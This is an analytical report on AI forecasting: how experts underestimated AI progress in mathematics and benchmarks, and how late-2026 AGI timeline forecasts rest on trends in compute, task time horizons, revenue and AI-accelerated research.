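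Experts also expected AI to take longer to solve a famous problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof within about a year, in 2026. That is consistent with the forecast, but the forecast implied a low chance of a solution so soon. A constant yearly chance that reaches 60% after 15 years is about 6% a year, and the experts presumably thought the early years less likely than the later ones.

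Around the end of 2025, when the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 18%, a participant in an online forum debate who took the benchmark seriously expected AI to saturate the tier in about five years. He or she also gave a 60% chance that AI would produce proofs good enough for a respectable mid-ranking journal within six to nine years, expecting AI to solve problems with known answers well before it could do real research. AI saturated Tier 4 in under a year, and the Navier–Stokes proof came in the same month.

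The other writer declined to give a date and doubted that FrontierMath scores were evidence about research at all, because models had done well on written tests for years without producing a notable new idea. The first writer replied that if success on a similar but easier task never counts, nobody can have evidence that an ability is coming until it has arrived.

### Do forecasters underestimate AI, or only mathematics?

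Some people infer from these errors that forecasts of AGI are probably too late as well. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, AI capabilities have consistently surprised experts for over a decade, and Todd writes that betting against deep learning has repeatedly been dangerous. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a blogger suggests that once AI can beat people at mathematics, little else that is fundamental will remain for it to achieve. He won the bet, but that doesn't show that his broader claim is correct.

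Alternatively, forecasters may have underestimated progress in the one field best suited to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The sceptic on the forum allowed that mathematics might turn out like protein folding, where the program AlphaFold made a breakthrough that did not extend to other fields. In that case, we could perhaps learn something about coding from the forecasting errors, but very little about work that is hard to check.

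Reinforcement learning may explain the surprises of 2025 and 2026, but not the earlier ones. Todd writes that teaching models to reason through reinforcement learning didn't seem to work before 2023, but Minerva beat the forecasts in 2022, after Google had trained it further on mathematical text. The Hypermind forecasters were also too pessimistic about MMLU that year, predicting 57.1% when the best model scored about 68%.

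To separate the two explanations, we would need forecasts about work that a program can't grade, preferably from the same people who forecast the mathematics results. They could predict, for instance, how often experts will accept research papers written by AI, or how many office jobs AI will be able to do from start to finish. AI should exceed these forecasts too if forecasters underestimate it in general, but not if they underestimate it only in mathematics and similar fields.

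### Records from outside mathematics

The 2025 survey covered several other subjects:

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (short computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

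The forecasters were almost exactly right about mathematics, too low on cybersecurity and computer use, and too high on software. This counts against the idea that mathematics is the only field where people underestimate AI. But a program can mark all four benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about work that is hard to mark. Revenue is better evidence, because customers must think the product is worth paying for. The forecasters predicted only about half the actual revenue. However, much of the money may come from programmers, and companies sometimes buy tools before knowing how useful the tools are.

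Automatic marking doesn't guarantee fast progress either. One of Steinhardt's four benchmarks tested whether models could recognise small pictures altered to fool them. A program can mark these answers as easily as mathematics answers, but models improved somewhat more slowly than the forecasters expected.

Forecasts about whole jobs have sometimes been much too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades an old survey in which the median AI expert expected a machine to provide telephone banking as well as a person could by 2022. This hadn't happened by the time of the grading, though the grader warns that such judgements are subjective. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would do better than radiologists within about five years. Almost ten years later, the number of radiologists was still growing, but employment is an imperfect measure of what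 AI can do. Hospitals may have legal or practical reasons to keep radiologists even if a program reads scans better.

The most optimistic forecasters have overestimated recent progress too. In early 2025, five researchers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people across a wide range of tasks by 2027. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the researchers checked their predictions in February 2026 and estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected. Naam argues that in their original scenario they also greatly overestimated the length of the real research tasks AI can complete, though he says such forecasters have often been very accurate.

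Forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so a general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors on mathematics. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and the median expert expected 60 times as much. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

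These records don't fully support either explanation. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast models improve on tests with an answer key, including tests outside mathematics. Forecasts about whole jobs show no similar pattern, but the evidence is limited, and the forecasts come from different people at different times.

Some more useful forecasts have yet to be scored. The tournament's questions for 2030 include how many people in rich countries will be working or looking for work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predict, for 2026, 2030 and 2040, what share of new hires at 15 top technology companies will have a year's experience or less. The median expert expects the share to stay close to its current low level. A much larger fall than predicted would be some evidence that experts underestimate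 how well AI can do ordinary work, although companies also hire fewer beginners in a weak economy.

### From past errors to AGI dates

Correcting an AGI forecast for past errors gives very different dates depending on which error is used. Suppose someone predicts AGI in 20 years. Progress on MATH was about four times as fast as forecasters expected, and dividing by four turns 20 years into five. The *AI 2027* team found that progress was only two-thirds as fast as expected, which turns 20 years into 30.

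We can't yet measure the errors in AGI forecasts directly, because AGI hasn't arrived by most forecasters' standards. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when developers would have it. Her best guess was that AGI would arrive around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes her conclusion as twenty years too late, but this judgement compares her forecast with newer forecasts, which could be too early.

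Accuracy on short-term forecasts does little to show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, those who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected this later. Two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve within six months to two years, because nobody can measure their accuracy on AGI itself.

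Christiano estimated in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. His odds would go from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. But he warned that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on "deep facts about intelligence".

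He could justify such a large change only because he had thought the medal so unlikely. Suppose someone else also gave transformative AI by 2040 a 25% chance, but gave the medal a 90% chance. Even if transformative AI by then were impossible without the medal, that person's forecast could rise to at most 0.25/0.9, or about 28%, under Bayes' rule. Someone who expected the mathematics results has little reason to move an AGI forecast earlier because of them.

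## What do the forecasts of AGI by 2030 rest on, and can they settle the question?

As of late 2026, some forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts at almost everything within about a year, while others put AGI around 2050. They disagree partly about how fast AI will improve. They also mean different things by AGI and attach different conditions to their dates, so forecasts decades apart don't always contradict each other.

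### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mostly forecasts narrower milestones than AGI. One is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for this of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. (Forecasters consider their median date as likely to be too early as too late.) In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

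Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the group's forecast in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They wrote the update in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

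Leaders of AI companies also give early dates. 80,000 Hours quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in January 2026 that if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2030, give or take a year, according to InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg recently raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July that "we are, like, in the singularity now". Nobody can score that statement as a forecast because it has no date or test.

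AI company leaders have a financial interest in such forecasts, since investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with an investment fund, also has one. He predicted AGI around 2027–2028 in a letter to his investors, according to Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*. But company leaders also see models before anyone else does. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that they were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that what they expected within six months took between six and 18. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, what they expect within three years would take between three and nine.

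Surveys of people outside the companies give later dates. In June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at 2050. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent.

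| Forecaster and date | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | No major pause | 40% by about 2029, 70% before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Brendan Halstead: 60% by January 2030 |
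| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | Median of August 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) |
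| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | AI matches people at any intellectual task | None | 2030, give or take a year |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI better than people at essentially everything | The exponential trend continues | A few years at most |
| Legg, November 2026 | AGI | None reported | 65% by 2028 |

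The conditions attached to a forecast can change it a good deal. The institute's experts gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date of 2050 applies only if it does. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%.

Surveys also go out of date quickly. AI Impacts ran another survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof in the same month that the survey results were published.

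### Computing power and training methods

Todd's article for 80,000 Hours gives more detailed reasoning than most forecasts. He argues that developers can keep improving AI at roughly the current rate until at least 2028, and that a few more years at this rate could be enough to reach AGI. After about 2030, he expects progress to slow unless AI can take over much of the research. He doesn't claim that AGI by 2030 is more likely than not, and says his probabilities can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

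Todd starts with computing power. The amount that developers use to train a leading model has grown more than fourfold a year. Researchers have also found better methods, which cut the computing needed for the same performance to about a tenth every two years, or a third every year. Together, these trends increase what Todd calls effective compute twelvefold a year (4 × 3), or about 250,000-fold over five years (12⁵). Todd himself gives a 300,000-fold increase from GPT-4, released in 2023, to the largest model that developers could train in about 2028. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about the same. GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4 could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams.

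This is a good reason to expect much better models, but it doesn't show what they will be able to do. Nobody can calculate from effective compute whether a model will be able to run a project or notice a bad research question.

Todd also concedes that pretraining has grown more slowly since developers found that reinforcement learning gave larger gains. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training computing in 2024 and now uses most of it. Raising its share from 1% to 50%, for example, would increase the computing it uses fiftyfold without any increase in the total, but raising it from 50% to 100% would only double it. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total, so the pace of 2024 to 2026 may overstate what reinforcement learning will add by 2030.

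Developers can also let models think for longer. OpenAI's agents produced more than 100 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes proof. A person thinking at 300 tokens a minute would need over 600 years without sleep to match that. But a search this large is worth the money only if someone can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, as they can by checking a proof in Lean.

Todd expects at least one new source of progress by 2030, because researchers have found one every year or two and look for another whenever an old one weakens. They are now trying to make models learn from less data and keep learning after training. But two or three past successes are a short record, and these problems may be harder than the earlier ones.

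### From three-hour tasks to month-long tasks

Todd's most precise extrapolation uses METR's time horizons. In September 2026 the best models could do three-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the length had been doubling every four months. If the doubling time stays the same, the wait for longer tasks is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / current length)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 56 times three hours. A 56-fold increase takes about 5.8 doublings (log₂ 56), or about 23 months on this trend, so models would complete month-long tasks around August 2028. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take another 3.6 doublings, or 14 months, until October 2029.

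The result depends heavily on the two starting figures. Before 2024 the doubling time was seven months. And by Naam's estimate, AI reaches 80% success at OpenAI's own research work only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. The dates for month-long tasks would then be:

| Starting length in September 2026 | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours (METR's tasks) | August 2028 | Early 2030 |
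| 16 minutes (OpenAI's internal tasks) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

Even the slowest of these calculations puts month-long tasks about five years away, so starting from the messier work delays the milestone but doesn't make it remote. However, Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work has grown more slowly than METR's. If so, it would be wrong to apply the four-month doubling time to the 16-minute starting point.

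It is also unclear how long a time horizon AGI would need. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is a judgement a person can reasonably make, not a measurement, and with a doubling time of four months it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

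### Extrapolating revenue

Todd also extrapolates revenue, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. The leading AI companies' annualized revenue is about $100 billion. It grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold yearly rate in the first nine months of 2026. It would reach $10 trillion in about four years at the slowest of those rates, and in less than three at the fastest. Todd guesses that a system earning that much would be close to AGI, in the sense of doing most remote work. For comparison, $10 trillion is a little under a tenth of the world's yearly output, about a quarter of which goes to white-collar workers.

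Todd calls the $10 trillion an order-of-magnitude guess, but a large error in it would hardly change the date. At threefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes about two years, so if $1 trillion were enough, the date would be only about two years earlier.

Sustaining such growth is more doubtful. Companies can spend freely on AI for programming while it is replacing expensive labour, but growth must slow once AI has taken over those tasks, unless it can also do other kinds of work. The extrapolation therefore assumes that AI will master new kinds of work, which is the main point in dispute. Even the AI Futures Project, which expects rapid progress, uses annual revenue growth of five- to sevenfold for the leading company, which is below Anthropic's rate of about tenfold.

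### Will AI speed up AI research?

AGI could arrive much sooner if AI starts to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project measures "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

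Nobody has measured the current uplift well. In two surveys of Anthropic staff, the average estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the staff may overestimate how much their own product helps them, and the surveys covered different groups. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from an experiment by METR, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months, which ends in the spring of 2030.

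Faster coding speeds up a whole job by less than it speeds up the coding. Todd gives the example of an engineer who spends half her time coding and the rest deciding what to build and coordinating with other people. If AI makes her coding ten times as fast, her work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so she is only about 1.8 times as productive.

METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecast in November. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests since October 2025, up from about 15. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

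METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration comes from AI. The acceleration adds 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

This evidence is weaker than the change in the forecast suggests. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. At 1.1, an 80% share would mean AI speeds up progress by only 8%. METR also concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the supporting evidence, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and checkable results, and nobody doubts that AI is improving fast at that kind of work.

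The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people who moved their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have listened to the companies months earlier. He also notes that small changes in an accelerating trend can change the date dramatically. A forecast that moves by three years after one report from one company could easily move back after the next.

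### Limits on growth around 2030

Todd expects growth in computing power to slow after about 2028, mainly because of a chip shortage. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could quickly increase its production of them while they were a small part of its output. They now take up around half of its most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling, production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

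Todd considers a case in which ASML's output lets world chip production grow by 20% a year from 2029, while chips become 30% more efficient each year. Together, these would increase computing power by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3), compared with the recent three- to fivefold a year. He estimates that progress that now takes two years would then take three to five, and could take five to seven if companies also ran short of new researchers.

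On the original time-horizon trend, models would go from month-long tasks in August 2028 to year-long tasks 14 months later. If that step takes 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, they would reach year-long tasks between mid-2030 and mid-2031.

The limits also affect when we should expect AGI. If AGI comes from adding computing power and researchers, it is more likely to arrive in the years when both are growing fastest. Todd therefore gives the next few years a higher probability than any later period of the same length. By the same reasoning, if there is still no AGI in 2032, we should expect a long wait. This is a good argument against spreading the probability evenly over the century, but it is not evidence that the computing power available by 2030 will be enough for AGI.

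AI revenue might fund enough investment to overcome the limits. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over five years, and an industry earning trillions could afford far more. But the industry would have to earn that revenue before the slowdown makes better models harder to build.

### Reasons to expect a longer path

Todd thinks the strongest case against AGI by 2030 is that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and most coding but stay poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context. This work is hard to check quickly, and the internet has few examples of it for a model to learn from. If most office jobs consist largely of such work, AI will remain a very good tool. An earlier article from 80,000 Hours (2025) illustrates the difference with a doctor. AI can already make an accurate diagnosis, but the doctor must also guide the patient through six months of treatment and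 respond as things change.

Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at this kind of work. Todd cites Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund and in January 2026 called AI's financial analysis garbage after the first few sentences. By May, Griffin said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. This is one man's opinion, but he had been a critic and his firm pays for the work. AI's skill at writing is more disputed. The New York Times found in March that most people preferred AI's prose to that of famous novelists, while thezvi, in *AI #196*, wrote in November that AI was still remarkably bad at writing. Both may be right, since a short passage of AI text can please most readers and still annoy someone who reads a lot of it.

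Other sceptics emphasise learning on the job. A new employee gets better over months as she learns what her colleagues want and which mistakes matter. Today's models don't keep updating their parameters as they work, and they need far more examples than a person does. According to Todd, Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can't do most jobs until developers solve this. Todd replies that larger models with room for more text might get far enough without a breakthrough. If they can read a full record of the project each time, they may not need to remember it.

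Some tasks also need data that doesn't exist yet. A model can practise a billion mathematics problems in a data centre, but it can't learn how a drug affects patients over five years in less than five years. Inc. Russia similarly argues that AI can't shorten the experiments needed to test its ideas in physics, chemistry and biology. This is a strong objection to predictions of rapid progress in medicine or manufacturing, but a weaker one to predictions of automated AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers.

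AI researchers are divided on whether current methods are enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 of them by the website Cybernews in early October 2026. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Yet 66% thought that AGI already existed or would within five years. At least 18% of respondents must be in both the 52% and the 66%, so quite a few presumably expect the breakthrough to come soon. The sample is small, and the report doesn't show that it is representative.

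Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay on pacing the frontier around the beginning of December, setting out what he wants from legislation. The AI Futures Project wants the whole industry to pause and governments to agree on a treaty afterwards. Its forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 assumes that nothing of the kind happens. If the forecast frightens people into a pause, 2027 could pass without such a system, and we would have no way to tell whether the forecast would have been right without the pause.

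### How much do these forecasts depend on mathematics?

Mathematics can support a forecast of AGI as one of many trends. Scores on FrontierMath rose quickly and could be extrapolated, but a trend can't be extended once a benchmark is saturated, and Todd's main extrapolations use revenue and time horizons. Epoch AI has a newer benchmark of 50 unsolved problems, of which AI had solved six by September 2026. Even solving all 50 wouldn't show how long AI takes to learn a job.

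The AI Futures Project relies on mathematics even less. Its stated reasons in April for forecasting earlier dates were longer time horizons, better coding agents, the growth of Anthropic's revenue, its tracking of *AI 2027* and the opinions of researchers at AI companies. Its August update added coding uplift. Mathematics benchmarks may affect the group's combined indexes, but removing every Olympiad result would leave its case almost unchanged.

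Mathematics has a larger role in showing that a training method works, because reinforcement learning took models from failing at research-level problems to solving them within two years. Todd admits he expected a wider gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. In August 2025 he gave AI about a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium standard by the end of 2027. The proofs are strong evidence that the gap was small, at least in mathematics. Anyone who expected AGI late mainly because they thought language models couldn't produce anything new now has reason to choose an earlier date.

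The same results are much weaker evidence for people whose doubts are about work that can't be checked quickly, because they already expected reinforcement learning to succeed in mathematics. Todd needs examples such as Griffin's to change their minds.

Finally, mathematical skill could help AI do AI research. Todd notes that AI is best at coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, which have much in common with that research. An AI that is better at mathematics might find a more efficient training method, which OpenAI or Anthropic could test within days. Skill in a few technical subjects could then bring AGI closer, even if none of it carried over directly to law or management.

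But researchers must also decide which experiments are worth running, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did this badly. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that are more encouraging for Todd, in which Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas. However, those tasks had checkable answers, so they may not have tested the judgement that the agents lacked. Neither result shows how much of AI research is mathematics, and the forecasts of faster research rely on data about coding.

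Legg's revision shows how difficult it is to isolate the effect of mathematics on a forecast. Raising his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, so he must have seen evidence that he considered nearly twice as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The magazine Inc. Russia links his change to the Riemann proof and other scientific results of late November, but doesn't quote his reasons. He also sees Google DeepMind's unreleased models, which could have influenced him more.

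### The Metaculus forecast moved later

On Metaculus, the median forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later in 11 months, while AI systems' Olympiad scores rose. In August 2025, just after the first gold medals, the median was April 2027. By July 2026, the month in which AI systems earned full marks, it was August 2028. If forecasters treated competition mathematics as a main sign of AGI, the date should have moved earlier.

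The passage of time alone could explain much of this movement. In August 2025, the median was 20 months away. If forecasters thought the event equally likely in every month, provided it hadn't already happened, the median would always stay 20 months away. By July 2026 it would have reached March 2028, and only the remaining five months of movement would need another explanation.

The rules of the Metaculus question may lead forecasters to choose a later date without becoming more doubtful about AI. The only mathematical test is a school exam, so progress at the Olympiad can't bring the date closer if the obstacle is an Atari game or a Turing test. Developers also have little reason to test a model on an old video game just to settle the question, so a capable system could exist for some time before anyone proves that it qualifies.

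The forecasters may also have already expected the full marks, since a better score in 2026 was unsurprising after the gold medals of 2025. Some may not have updated their answers by the end of July, and the people answering the question may have changed during the year. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came later, so the July figure doesn't reflect any reaction to them.

The test therefore shows that a prominent AGI forecast can move later even as Olympiad scores reach the maximum, but not that forecasters consider mathematics irrelevant. In the same year, the AI Futures Project, which was watching the same models but asking different questions about them, moved its dates earlier because of progress in coding and AI research.

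### Can a date show whether a system is general?

Someone who forecasts AGI for 2028 has already decided that no current system is AGI, so the forecast can't be evidence for that decision. The Cybernews survey gave every researcher the same definition of AGI, a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Even so, 22% thought AGI already existed. They disagree with their colleagues more about what current systems can do than about the speed of progress. They could settle that disagreement by testing the systems, but not by forecasting.

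Even knowing exactly when AGI will arrive wouldn't tell us whether solving competition mathematics shows human-level general reasoning. Suppose a system meeting the strictest definition of AGI appears in 2029. If it is a slightly improved version of Opus 5, that would suggest that the mathematics of 2026 came from something close to general reasoning. If it uses a method that nobody has invented yet, the systems that excelled at Olympiad problems in 2026 could have been as narrow as Deep Blue. A date of 2060 would be just as ambiguous, because today's systems might reason quite generally but lack memory, or chips might become scarce before developers could build AGI.

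Some people expect AGI soon partly because AI has become so good at mathematics. If they then cite that forecast as evidence that solving mathematics shows general reasoning, they count the same evidence twice.

A conditional forecast could be more useful, because it would show what people think success in mathematics implies. Forecasters could consider two models released in the same month in 2027, one that scores at least 41 at that year's Olympiad and one that scores below 30, and estimate the chance that each completes most of the office tasks on OSWorld 2.0. Answers of 60% and 55% would mean they think the Olympiad score is little help in predicting performance on office work, while 60% and 10% would mean they think it is a very good guide.

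Unlike a date for AGI, these forecasts could be scored within a year, and the results would matter more than the forecasts. If models that are better at mathematics regularly turned out to be no better at office work, that would count against using the Olympiad as a proxy. A large difference in office work would be harder to interpret, because the model that is better at mathematics might be larger and better at everything. To account for this, forecasters could add the condition that the models have similar scores on tests outside mathematics. Few pairs of models may meet that condition, and the forecast can't be scored if none do.
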